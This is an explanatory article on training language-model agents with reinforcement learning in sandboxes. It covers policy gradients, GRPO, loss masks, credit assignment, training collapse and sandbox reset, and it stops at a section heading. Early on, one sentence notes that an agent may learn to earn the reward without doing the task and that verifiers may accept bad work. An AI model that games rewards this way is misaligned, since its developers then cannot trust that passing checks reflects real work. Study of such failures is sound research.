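# Reinforcement learning for language-model agents in sandboxes: rewards from verifiers and the failures they bring

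## Reinforcement learning for language models and for agents that use tools

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program acts, something scores the outcome, and a training procedure changes the program to make actions that scored well more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, first used the method to improve single answers to single requests. They now also use it on *agents*, language models that work at a task over many turns by running commands, editing files or clicking through web pages, receiving the result of each action before taking the next. Agents work in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer that keeps their actions from affecting other systems. At the end, a *verifier*, usually a program that runs tests, scores the outcome.

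Training an agent in a sandbox can fail in ways that training on single answers cannot. The sandbox may start in the wrong state, the agent may run out of time before finishing the task, or the verifier may accept bad work. The agent may also learn to earn the reward without doing the task.

### Tokens, policies and the policy gradient

A language model processes text as *tokens*, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software samples one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it samples a special token that marks the end of the answer.

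This procedure closely fits the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models, defines a *policy* as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. When a model answers a prompt, the state is the prompt plus the tokens produced so far, and the action is the next token (Wolfe, *Agentic RL*). The language model is therefore the policy. Its *weights*, the billions of numbers inside it, determine the probabilities, and training changes the weights.

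The reward is usually a single number given for the finished answer, and it does not show what a better answer would have been. The *policy gradient* uses these numbers to adjust the model's weights. The trainer (the software that runs the training) has the model answer the same prompt several times, and the answers differ because the model samples tokens at random. For each token in each answer, the trainer calculates the direction in which a small change to the weights would make that token more probable. It moves the weights in that direction if the answer scored above a baseline, and in the opposite direction if it scored below. The further the score is from the baseline, the larger the move. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) identifies the REINFORCE algorithm of 1992 as the foundation of this family of methods and explains that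 the baseline reduces noise in the update.

Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question four times and gets it right once, for scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the baseline is the average score, 0.25, each token in the right answer gets an upward push of 0.75, and each token in the wrong answers gets a downward push of 0.25. A pointless detour in the right answer therefore gets the same push as the decisive step. It takes many prompts for training to favor the useful tokens over the incidental ones. If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, every score would equal the baseline and there would be no push.

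### Human preferences and the one-step problem

For most requests, no program can compute whether an answer is good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore trains a second model to predict what people prefer. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Paid workers compare answers to the same prompt, in the simplest case two at a time, and choose the better one. A *reward model*, typically a language model altered to output a single number, then learns to give the chosen answer the higher number. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the numbers given to the two answers. Equal numbers mean an even chance, and a gap of 2 means about an 88% chance that a person prefers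 the higher-scored answer.

Reward models are a rough proxy for human judgment. In the work that Lambert and colleagues cite, they agreed with human raters in about 60 to 75% of cases. A policy that drifts far from the model it started as may therefore find answers that the reward model overrates, so trainers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model.

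In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for reinforcement learning on language models. According to Lambert, its training had three steps: imitation of about 10,000 example answers, a reward model built from comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. In the last step, the trainer draws a prompt from a dataset, the policy produces one answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. The trainer then draws the next prompt from the dataset, regardless of the answer.

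In reinforcement learning, this kind of problem is called a *contextual bandit*. The learner receives a context (here the prompt), makes one choice, collects a reward, and does not influence the next round's context. The whole answer counts as one choice, even if it is 500 tokens long. Lambert and colleagues start from a token-by-token description, in which each next token is an action. They then treat the full sequence as the action, because no reward arrives before the end of the sequence and later rewards count in full, without the discount that other kinds of reinforcement learning often apply.

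Treating the whole answer as one step loses little, because nothing from outside enters between tokens. The state after each token is simply the old text with that token added. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so drawing 500 tokens in a row is equivalent to drawing one item from an enormous list of possible answers. "One step" here means one exchange with the outside world, and RLHF has only one such exchange per answer.

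### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics, the trainer can often do without the reward model because the problems have known answers. A program compares the model's final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This is usually called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Lambert traces its rise from Tülu 3 to DeepSeek R1. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, used it on about 10,000 prompts to improve skills such as mathematics. DeepSeek R1 used it at large scale to produce a model that reasons at length before answering.

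*GLM-5* (2026) describes a reasoning stage of training on mathematics, science, code and problems that call for a tool. The model made 32 attempts at each problem, and each attempt received a pass-or-fail reward. The developers kept mathematics and science problems that their previous model solved rarely or never but that stronger models could solve. Some of the scores came from judge models rather than from simple comparisons.

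A problem that the model answers in one go is still a bandit problem, with one prompt, one answer and one score, although the reward comes from a different place. Tool use changes this. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained on the same competition mathematics problems both with and without a tool for running Python code. The model produces every token after the prompt when it has no tool, but when it uses one, text that it did not produce enters partway through.

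Wolfe describes how this works in ToRL, a system for mathematics problems. When the model finishes a block of code, generation pauses while a sandbox runs it, and the output is added to the text before the model continues. Most of the experiments allowed only one run of code per problem, and the reward depended mainly on the final answer. Even so, the share of problems on which the model used code rose from 40% to 80% over 100 training steps.

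### The agent loop

An agent repeats that pause many times over, in a sandbox that keeps its files and running programs from one action to the next. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, describe the loop as Amazon runs it for repairs to software:

1. The trainer selects a task. It consists of a written description of a fault (an *issue*), a code repository at a fixed point in its history, the software that the code needs, and a set of tests. The trainer starts a sandbox with the repository inside.
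2. The model receives the issue and produces an *action*, such as a command that lists the files.
3. The sandbox carries out the command and returns the *observation*, here the list of files, which the trainer adds to the model's text.
4. The model produces the next action. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the agent stops.
5. The trainer extracts the *patch*, the difference between the repository as the agent left it and as it was at the start. It applies the patch in a second sandbox and runs the tests there.
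6. The test results give the reward. The trainer deletes both sandboxes and passes the reward to the part of the system that updates the weights.

A *turn* is one action and its observation, an *episode* is a complete attempt, and a *trajectory* is the full record of an episode's actions and observations. Other kinds of task use the same loop with different actions and a different verifier, and shared software interfaces now support it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one of them, OpenEnv, which has a small set of commands. The command `reset` starts an episode and returns the first observation. Each call to `step` then takes one action and returns an observation, a reward and a flag for whether the episode is over.

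The bandit description no longer holds. As Wolfe points out, the state now has two parts, the text in front of the model and the condition of the environment, and the model has access to the environment's condition only through observations. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process. A file deleted in turn 3 is still missing in turn 40. The same command can also return different results at different times, for instance when it depends on a network. A trainer therefore has to run both the model and the sandbox to produce an episode, and the quality of what the model learns depends on both.

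### Kinds of environment, and how widely laboratories use them

An *environment* is the set of actions the model can take, together with everything that determines their effects, such as a file system or a simulated website. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build environments, use this definition in a piece for the research institute Epoch AI. A *task* adds a prompt and a way of scoring. People use the terms loosely, and for coding one environment often holds exactly one task.

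Code repositories are the best-established kind of training environment. Public projects on GitHub have many past fixes that came with tests, and collections such as SWE-Gym and SWE-smith turn these projects into training tasks. The GLM-5 developers used more than 10,000 software-engineering environments. There is no similar ready supply of tasks for terminal work, where the agent types commands to administer a system or process data. *SETA* (2026) is one attempt to fill this gap by converting material from diverse sources into terminal tasks with a working check.

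In web and desktop tasks, the agent operates a graphical interface. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes sandboxes with an Android system and 20 applications, others with a full Ubuntu desktop, and others for web browsing. Up to 10,000 sandboxes could run in parallel. Business software overlaps with this category, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed saw it as a major area of growth. Typical tasks are filing an expense report, building a pivot table in a copy of Excel, or updating customer records. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a financial task in which the agent searches company filings, retrieves evidence and submits an answer with its sources. The quality of environments varies a good deal, and one researcher complained to Barber and Denain of copied websites too buggy to use for training.

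Technical reports from 2026 show that such training is now routine. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single training stage that covers terminals, office work, software engineering, search and tool use alongside mathematics and ordinary chat. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers at the Chinese company Kuaishou trained separate specialist models for five areas, including software engineering, terminals and web search, then merged them into one model. They ran tens of thousands of sandboxes at once.

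The largest published figures come from DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3 million sandboxes a day on one unit of around 160 machines, with more than 380,000 existing at once. These figures include tests of finished models as well as training. At Amazon, Yan and colleagues count 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks of October 2026. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a smaller project, reports creating a little over 100,000 sandboxes in all of its training and evaluation.

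The companies with the strongest models publish less, and the evidence about them is mostly on spending and prices. Barber and Denain cite a press report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Their interviewees mostly priced one task at $200 to $2,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack may cost around $300,000.

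Computing usually costs more than the tasks do. For its software-engineering stage, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reports using 64 tasks with 16 attempts each for one update of the weights. At up to 196,608 tokens per trajectory, these 1,024 trajectories can total about 200 million tokens. In three groups of Amazon's runs, the sandboxes cost only 1.7 to 4.0% as much as the graphics processors (GPUs) that ran and trained the model. In a sample of Amazon's traces, sandboxes were idle for 74 to 91% of their running time while the model generated the next action.

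### A running example

In an invented example, a repository contains a function that reads dates. Its documentation puts the day first, so 04/03/2026 means 4 March, but the function returns 3 April. The agent's task is to fix this bug. It can run commands and edit files, and it has a *budget* of 60 turns, after which the trainer ends the episode even if the agent has not submitted anything.

The trainer starts eight episodes of this task, each in its own sandbox with the same files and the same issue. These episodes form a *group*, and the trainer will compare their rewards with one another. The same policy acts in all eight, but the episodes soon diverge because token sampling is random.

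- Episodes 1, 2 and 3 submit a correct fix.
- Episodes 4 and 5 submit a wrong one. Their patches repair dates written with slashes and still misread dates written with dots.
- Episodes 6, 7 and 8 reach the limit of 60 turns without submitting.

In episodes 6 and 7 the code is still broken at the cut-off. In episode 8 the correct fix is already in place, but the agent runs out of turns during a last round of checks. Whether episode 8 earns a reward depends on whether the designers set the verifier to score only what an agent submits or whatever the sandbox holds at the end.

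The table sets this kind of training beside RLHF. Its first rows follow the formal comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

| | Single-answer RLHF | Many-turn training in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A prompt from a dataset | A task description and a sandbox with its files, software and running programs |
| Actions | One answer, token by token | Many actions: text, commands, file edits, clicks |
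| Observations | None after the prompt | The result of each action, such as command output or a screenshot |
| Source of reward | A reward model that predicts human preferences | A verifier, usually after the last turn; some designs also reward intermediate steps |
| Length | One step | Many turns: at most 60 in the example, and up to 196,608 tokens in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* |
| Cost | Generating and scoring one text | Generating text at every turn, plus a sandbox for the whole episode; half of those that Huang and colleagues sampled lasted longer than about 15 to 17 minutes |

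## How a many-turn episode becomes a training update

When the eight episodes of the date bug have ended, the trainer must turn the eight trajectories and their scores into a change in the model's weights. It needs the probability that the model gave to each of its actions, and a number that sets how strongly to raise or lower that probability. Most methods calculate the probabilities in much the same way but differ in how they set the number, because a single score at the end of a long episode gives little information about which turns earned it.

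### The formal model

The agent loop is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) defines a POMDP for software repair, and its parts apply directly to the date bug.

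| Part | Meaning | In the bug fix |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, z_t | The complete condition of the environment at turn t | Every file in the repository, the installed software, the running programs |
| Action, a_t | What the model writes in one turn | Some reasoning and a command, such as a search for the function that reads dates |
| Transition, T(z′ given z, a) | The probability that action a turns state z into state z′ | An edit changes a file; a search leaves the files as they were |
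| Observation, o_t | What the environment returns | The lines that the search printed; o_0 is the issue |
| History, h_t | Everything so far: o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t | The text in front of the model |
| Terminal reward, R(τ) | The score of the whole trajectory τ | 1 if the submitted patch passes the tests, otherwise 0 |

The faulty line is in the hidden state from the start, but it enters the history only when the agent opens the right file. The policy can use only the history, so the probability it assigns to action a_t is π_θ(a_t | h_t), where θ is the model's weights.

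As with a single answer, the probability of an action is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

π_θ(a_t | h_t) = π_θ(token 1 | h_t) × π_θ(token 2 | h_t, token 1) × …

If a command has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the model had a 36% chance of writing that command.

The probability of a whole trajectory multiplies these terms over all turns and adds a second kind of term, the probability that the environment returned each observation. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, write out this product for agents that use tools. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the trainer then asks how the sum changes with the weights. The environment's terms do not change at all, because the model's weights have no effect on how a given command runs. They drop out, which leaves the policy gradient for many turns:

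change in weights ∝ average over trajectories of Σ_t (R(τ) − b) × ∇ log π_θ(a_t | h_t)

Here b is the baseline and ∇ log π_θ is the direction in weight space that makes the action more probable. The trainer therefore has to run the sandbox but doesn't need a mathematical model of it.

### The group-relative update

The usual choice for b comes from *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced for mathematical problems in 2024. The baseline is the average reward of the group, so the advantage of episode i is

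Â_i = R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)

where G is the number of episodes in the group. The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token that the model wrote in episode i receives the same Â_i.

A trainer can handle unfinished episodes in several ways. If it scores them 0, the rewards in the running example are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484.

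| Episodes | Outcome | Reward | Advantage | Advantage divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Correct fix submitted | 1 | +0.625 | +1.29 |
| 4, 5 | Wrong fix submitted | 0 | −0.375 | −0.77 |
| 6, 7, 8 | Out of turns | 0 | −0.375 | −0.77 |

Episode 8, with the correct fix already in its files, gets the same negative push as episodes that never came near one.

Dividing by the standard deviation can give very easy and very hard tasks outsized updates, as Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) warn in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. If only one of the eight episodes had passed, its advantage would have been 0.875 before the division and 2.65 after it, about twice the 1.29 in the table. In their experiments, leaving out the division helped on the harder tasks and made no clear difference on the others.

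GRPO also limits how far one batch of episodes can move the policy. For each token the trainer computes a ratio ρ, the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the episode. The quantity it maximizes is

min(ρ × Â_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â_i)

averaged over tokens and episodes. The clip function holds ρ within the given bounds, and ε is often 0.2. If a token in episode 1 had probability 0.10 when the model wrote it and has 0.13 after some updates, ρ is 1.3. That is above the limit of 1.2, so the token gets no further push from this batch.

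The trainer's averaging method affects how much weight long episodes get. GRPO averages within each episode first, so a token in a 60-turn episode counts a third as much as one in a 20-turn episode with turns of the same length. DAPO, a 2025 revision of GRPO, averages over all tokens in the batch at once, so each token counts equally and long episodes have more influence on the result.

### The loss mask

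A trajectory is one string of tokens, and the model wrote only some of them. The rest are observations such as file listings, source code and test logs. The trainer must run the whole string through the model, because the probability of each action depends on everything before it. A loss mask then marks the model's tokens with 1 and the observation tokens with 0, and only tokens marked 1 contribute to the update. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the straightforward way to extend single-answer training to many turns.

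The mask drops the environment's terms from the update, as the derivation above requires. Without it, the trainer would treat observations as if the model had chosen them. After a passing episode, the update would raise the probability of the test log that the sandbox printed, and after a failing one, it would lower the probability of source code that the agent had only read. Neither change helps the model choose better commands. If an episode contains 3,000 tokens of reasoning and commands and 27,000 tokens of output, nine tenths of the tokens trained on would be text that the model did not write. The model might also learn to write command output itself when it should stop and wait for the sandbox, and then continue from invented results.

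Trainers can also mask some of the model's own text. Before reinforcement learning, Golubev and colleagues trained their model to imitate successful episodes, but they masked the turns in which it had written a badly formatted command, so the model learned from the rest of the episode without copying the mistake.

### The Nebius training run

Golubev and colleagues used one advantage per episode to train Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters. Before training, the model solved 11.4% of the 500 real GitHub issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark with a single attempt at each. It often failed because it did not follow the format for commands.

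The researchers filtered 21,336 tasks down to 7,249, partly by removing those whose tests gave inconsistent results over 50 runs. Training the model to imitate 6,548 of its own successful episodes raised its score to 20.5%. They then used reinforcement learning with DAPO, running ten episodes per task and giving each a reward of 1 or 0, minus a penalty for very long episodes. A first stage with a context limit of about 65,000 tokens raised the score to 35.7%, and doubling both the context limit and the number of turns in a second stage raised it to 39.0%.

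On newer tasks from outside the training set, the final model solved 35.0% of those from May 2025 and 31.7% of those from June. Before the second stage, the model had solved 36.5% and 31.2%, so that stage made almost no difference on these tasks. Most of the improvement on all three test sets had come by the end of the first stage.

### Which turns earned the reward

Suppose that in episode 1 the agent spends six turns reading the project's license and its list of past changes, then opens the right file and corrects the order of day and month. Every token of those six useless turns gets +0.625, the same as the edit that fixed the bug. In episode 4 the agent finds the right function and repairs dates written with slashes, which any full fix must do. These steps get −0.375, the same as the decision to submit without testing a date written with dots.

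Averaging over many groups corrects some of this, as it does for single answers, but in longer episodes more incidental turns share each score and the averaging needs more data. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that *credit assignment*, working out which actions deserve the reward, becomes harder as episodes grow when the only reward comes at the end.

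### A value estimate for every turn

*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which predates GRPO, offers one remedy. It trains a second model, the *critic*, to predict the eventual reward from the history so far. In the simplest case, the advantage of a turn is the change in that prediction. If the predicted chance of success rises from 0.35 to 0.60 when the agent opens the right file, that turn has an advantage of +0.25. Reading the license leaves the prediction at 0.35, so that turn has an advantage of 0. At the last turn, the actual reward replaces the new prediction, so submitting a wrong patch, which earns a reward of 0, after a prediction of 0.90 gives an advantage of −0.90.

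In earlier implementations, the critic made a prediction at every token. Li and colleagues argue that this makes its task unnecessarily hard, because the history grows one token at a time within an action and then jumps by a whole block of output. Turn-PPO treats each whole response as a single action, and its critic predicts once per turn. This also makes it practical to discount later rewards. A discount of 0.99 per turn leaves 55% of the reward after 60 turns, whereas 0.99 per token leaves less than 0.01% after 1,000 tokens.

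They tested Turn-PPO on WebShop, a simulated online store, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and found that its main benefit was stability. Where GRPO training ran to the end, the gains were small, with the average reward on WebShop rising from 0.72 to 0.75 with one model and from 0.78 to 0.80 with another. On Sokoban, GRPO training broke down with both models, while Turn-PPO reached rewards of 2.29 and 3.74, compared with 1.93 and 2.90 for the per-token critic.

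Using a critic means training a second large model. The critic needed a learning rate 5 to 10 times that of the policy, and small changes to either rate could make training fail. Li and colleagues did not test software tasks, where judging a half-finished repair in a large repository is likely to be harder than judging a half-finished shopping trip.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

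GiGPO, a method by Feng and colleagues, does not need a critic. It finds steps in a group's trajectories where the environment was in exactly the same state, and compares what the agent did next. In WebShop, for example, several episodes may reach the same page of search results. In one, the agent clicks the wrong product, goes back, clicks the right one and succeeds. In another, it moves to the next page and fails. The trainer can rank these three clicks because they all started from the same page. Clicking the right product ranks first, clicking the wrong one ranks second because the later success is discounted more, and moving to the next page ranks last. GiGPO turns this comparison into a step-level advantage and adds it to the episode's ordinary advantage.

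With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method raised success on WebShop from 56.8% under GRPO to 67.4%. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, it raised success from 72.8% to 86.1%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 9.1 points on WebShop and 12.6 on ALFWorld. The method needs no extra episodes, and its calculations added about half a second to training iterations of about six minutes.

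GiGPO needs states that repeat. In ALFWorld more than 65% of states did, partly because untrained agents keep returning to states they have already visited. Without any repeats, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. Software repair has few useful repeats. All eight episodes of the date bug begin in the same state, and the files stay identical until the first edit. But by then each agent has read different things, so the same next command may be sensible in one episode and pointless in another. After the first edits, the files differ as well.

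Tao and colleagues tried the method on search tasks, where an agent looks through documents for an answer. Its average score over four benchmarks was lower than plain GRPO's, at 26.5 against 29.5 for a small model and 29.7 against 32.5 for a larger one. Each score comes from a single training run, but the method did worse with both models.

### Methods from 2026

Tao and colleagues' own method, TRACE, measures progress by how predictable the correct answer has become. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the trajectory so far and computes the average log-probability of the known answer. The distance of this number from zero, plus a small constant, is the remaining gap d. A tool call that moves the gap from d_k to d_{k+1} earns log(d_k / d_{k+1}). Halving the gap earns log 2, or about 0.69; leaving it unchanged earns 0; widening it earns negative credit. The sum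 of these credits depends only on the first and last gaps, so an agent can't collect more by adding pointless searches. Because a search often helps only when the agent opens a result later, TRACE spreads credit over a window of three calls, which weakens that guarantee somewhat. It then adds this credit, at a low weight, to the GRPO advantage.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult searches in a fixed set of documents, TRACE scored 35.6 against GRPO's 30.0 with the small model and 42.6 against 36.4 with the larger one. With too long a window, the small model trained with TRACE scored only 28.9, below GRPO. TRACE's need for a short, known answer is a larger obstacle for software. The date bug has many correct patches, so the probability of any one of them is a doubtful measure of progress. Tao and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work for patches that span several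 files.

A sandbox allows a more direct test, which is to return to an earlier turn and try a different action. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) select up to four turns in each episode, favoring those where the model was uncertain and those that changed files. For each selected turn, they restore the sandbox to its state before the turn, have the model take a different action, and let it continue to the end. The original action's advantage is the original reward minus the new branch's reward. Episode 4 had a reward of 0, so if a different edit had led to a pass, the original edit would get an advantage of 0 − 1 = −1. If the new branch had also failed, the original edit would get 0. All other turns keep their GRPO advantage.

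With a 14-billion-parameter model, the method reached 41.7% on SWE-bench Verified after 24,000 episodes. GRPO, run for the same time on the same hardware, used 37,824 episodes and reached 36.7%. A further comparison at a smaller budget suggests that the gain comes from better credit assignment and not just from seeing more attempts. Using the branches to score the original actions gave 36.2%, while training directly on the better branches gave 34.4%.

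All of this depends on restoring sandboxes exactly and with little overhead. Li and colleagues trained only on tasks that had passed a check for consistent behavior. In their test, with one training run per setting, doubling the overhead of restoring and replaying lowered the score from 36.2% to 34.8%, and quadrupling it lowered the score to 33.2%, just under GRPO's 33.4%.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, question whether finding the important turn is the right aim. Their agent handles customer requests in a simulated store, and a verifier checks the final database. They made several versions of a single update from the same batch of episodes. One version spread each episode's advantage evenly over its turns, another concentrated it on the turns where the database had moved toward the goal, and a third concentrated it on randomly chosen turns. The held-out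 score was 0.522 before the update. It rose to 0.563 with even spreading, but fell to 0.510 when the advantage was concentrated on progress turns and to 0.513 when it was concentrated on random ones.

They explain that the measured progress nearly always fell on one turn, the final write to the database, while success took a chain of 5 to 8 tool calls. Crediting only that write gives no credit to the earlier calls it depends on, such as looking up an order before exchanging it.

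The experiment covers one update, so it cannot show how a long training run would end. It also doesn't refute the methods above, which keep the episode's advantage on most or all turns and add new information from a frozen model or a second run. It is still a useful control, because if crediting random turns works as well as crediting chosen ones, the choice of turns did not produce the gain.

### Why sampling and training must match

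All these updates require the probabilities with which the model generated its tokens. In practice, one program generates the episodes and another computes the update, and the two can compute different probabilities for the same tokens.

Sampling settings are one cause of mismatch between the generator's probabilities and the trainer's. Many generators can discard unlikely tokens before choosing. *Top-k* keeps only the k most probable tokens, and *min-p* drops those far less probable than the leading one. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the generator keeps two, it samples them with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The trainer still calculates with 0.6 and 0.3, so its ratios are wrong. The third token is never sampled, so the model never learns whether it would have been better.

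This happened in the Nebius run when Golubev and colleagues upgraded vLLM, the software that generated their episodes, partway through training. The new version read default settings from the model's configuration files, which turned on top-k and min-p filtering. Evaluation scores rose at first, which makes such a fault hard to catch. Performance fell after 5 to 10 iterations and recovered once the team restored unfiltered sampling.

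Tokenization is another cause, because the same text can correspond to more than one sequence of tokens. A model might generate "2026" as "20" and "26", while the tokenizer, given the finished text, splits it into "202" and "6". If the system stores trajectories as text and tokenizes them again for training, the trainer computes probabilities for tokens that the model never generated, some of which may be extremely unlikely. Reformatting a tool call, even by a single space, has the same effect. It is safer to store the original tokens and train on exactly those.

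The text before an action can also differ between acting and training. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) inserted an empty reasoning block before each of one model's actions to stop it from reasoning at length, then removed the block for the update. The trainer therefore calculated each action's probability from different preceding text than the model had when it acted.

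Finally, the episodes may come from an older copy of the model. Episodes can take many minutes, so some systems keep the GPUs busy by updating the weights while other episodes are still running. The ratio ρ corrects for this, but it works well only for small differences. Suppose a token's probability has risen from 0.02 to 0.05 since the episode, so that ρ is 2.5. With a positive advantage, clipping removes the token from the update. With a negative advantage, the formula takes the lower, unclipped value, and the token's gradient is 2.5 times as large as it would be at ρ = 1. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes SORL, a method that addresses the resulting instability in long agent tasks.

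Small errors also multiply when a method treats a whole turn as one action. A 1% error in the same direction on every token becomes a factor of about 145 over 500 tokens.

### Training collapse

Training can also fail abruptly, with rewards that drop to almost nothing and do not recover. Wang and colleagues proposed one explanation in RAGEN, their 2025 framework for training agents over many turns. As Li and colleagues describe it in their Turn-PPO study, the problem is *entropy collapse*, a loss of variety in the model's choices. The episodes in a group become alike, and their rewards barely differ. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation of those rewards can then turn trivial differences into large advantages. RAGEN's remedy includes filtering which trajectories to train on.

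Li and colleagues tested this explanation on WebShop with a small model that reasoned at length, using code based on RAGEN. Removing the division by the standard deviation did not prevent the collapse, and the spread of rewards during training did not fit the explanation well either. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference, and including more distinct tasks in each batch only delayed the collapse. Training with a critic prevented it. They conclude that GRPO's noisy estimates and its equal credit for all turns lead the model to overtrain on easy turns. That is plausible, but switching to a critic changes both the estimates and the way credit is assigned, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

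Hao and colleagues studied what models write as they collapse during training. They trained two models of under 2 billion parameters on 300 tool-use problems from BFCL-V3, a benchmark of conversations that call for several tools. With GRPO alone, one model's average score fell from 3.5 to 0 and the other's from 12.5 to 1.5. The damage began with control tokens, the markers that open a tool call or end a turn. At first, fragments of tool-call markup appeared inside ordinary answers. By the end, a model would open a tool call and immediately end its turn.

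Training had ruined the first model's use of one tool-call format but left most of its ability to use tools intact. On another benchmark, ACEBench, the model's score fell from 31.6 to 0 after GRPO when it had to use the format from training. With a different format, its score fell only from 26.0 to 24.75. The update rule may help to explain this, since control tokens occur in every turn and are therefore affected by every turn's update, regardless of how useful the turn was.

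How much supervised examples helped depended on when the model saw them. With imitation before reinforcement learning, the first model finished at 17.25, hardly more than the 16.75 it had from imitation alone. The second model still collapsed to 0. Alternating imitation with reinforcement learning worked better. When the team inserted correct solutions to problems the model had failed in every attempt, the scores reached 20.0 and 23.25. Adding written reflections on the model's own episodes gave 25.75 and 19.5.

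The training that produced these gains also reduced flexibility. On ACEBench with the unfamiliar format, the first model scored 8.75 after training with inserted solutions and 12.0 with reflections added, both less than half its score before any training.

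## What state the sandbox starts from, keeps and shares

The group comparison treats the eight episodes of the date bug as eight attempts at the same problem. That is only true if every sandbox starts in the same state, which includes much more than the files in the repository.

### The layers of state

The *state* of an environment is everything that can affect the result of the agent's next command or the verifier's score. It has several layers, and restoring one may not restore the others.

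| Layer | What it includes | In the date bug |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The repository, installed software, settings in home and system folders | The faulty function, and any installed copy of it elsewhere on the disk |
| Running processes | Shells, servers and background jobs, with the data they hold in memory | The agent's shell, with its current folder and variables |
| Databases | Records that a task reads or changes | None; in a simulated store, the customers and orders |
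| Clock and randomness | The date, the time zone, random seeds | A test that uses today's date |
| Network services | Package servers, websites, remote programs | The server from which the agent installs a testing tool |
| Shared caches | Stored copies of packages or web pages that many sandboxes use | A stored copy of a date library |

The sandbox's clock can change a test's result, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a test writes today's date and reads it back, and the function being tested confuses the day with the month. The function passes on 5 May, because 05/05/2026 is the same date in either order, but fails on 6 May. To catch differences of this kind, Yan and colleagues at Amazon run a probe inside each grading sandbox. It compares settings such as the time zone, the random seed for hashing, the memory limit and network access with the values that the task declares.

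### Reset, isolation, and saving in mid-episode

Before an episode, a *reset* returns the sandbox and everything it depends on to the defined starting state. *Isolation* keeps actions in one sandbox from affecting other sandboxes or the outside world while the episode runs. A *snapshot* saves the current state so the trainer can later restore it and continue from there.

None of these guarantees the others. A well-isolated sandbox can still contain an earlier agent's files if the trainer reuses it, and a new sandbox can still share a writable cache with thousands of others. Restoring a snapshot from turn 20 brings back the agent's edits, which a reset has to remove. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report from Alibaba on training its agent model ROME, describes a sandbox manager with one command that returns an environment to its default state and another that saves its current state as a new starting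 image.

The simplest reset is to delete the sandbox and build a new one from the same image, a stored copy of a prepared file system. Restoring a snapshot taken before any agent has acted can be faster. *Rufus-Air* (2026) prepares a virtual machine once, saves it with its processes running, restores that snapshot for every trajectory and destroys the machine at the end.

*CUA-Sandbox* (2026) lets many environments for agents that operate desktop software share one running application, while each environment keeps its changeable data in a private "state capsule". A reset acts only on the capsule, so the application doesn't have to restart. This works only if the capsule holds everything an agent can change, because any change left in the shared application would carry over to other environments.

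### Why a group needs identical starting states

Let V(s) be the average reward that the current policy earns from starting state s. The reward of episode i is then V(s_i) plus a remainder e_i, which reflects what happened after the start. Subtracting the group average gives

Â_i = (e_i − mean(e)) + (V(s_i) − mean(V))

If the sandboxes all start in the same state, the second bracket is zero and the advantage depends only on what happened during the episodes. If four of the eight sandboxes lack a testing tool, and the policy succeeds 60% of the time with the tool and 10% without it, the average success rate is 0.35. Before the agent acts, episodes with the tool then have an expected advantage of +0.25 and the others have −0.25.

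If such faults occur at random, these errors largely cancel over many groups, because the agent's actions didn't cause the faults. The errors still add noise to every update, and the policy spends part of its training learning to cope with broken sandboxes. If the faults depend on what the agent does, the errors don't cancel, and training can favor the wrong behavior.

### Leftovers from an earlier episode

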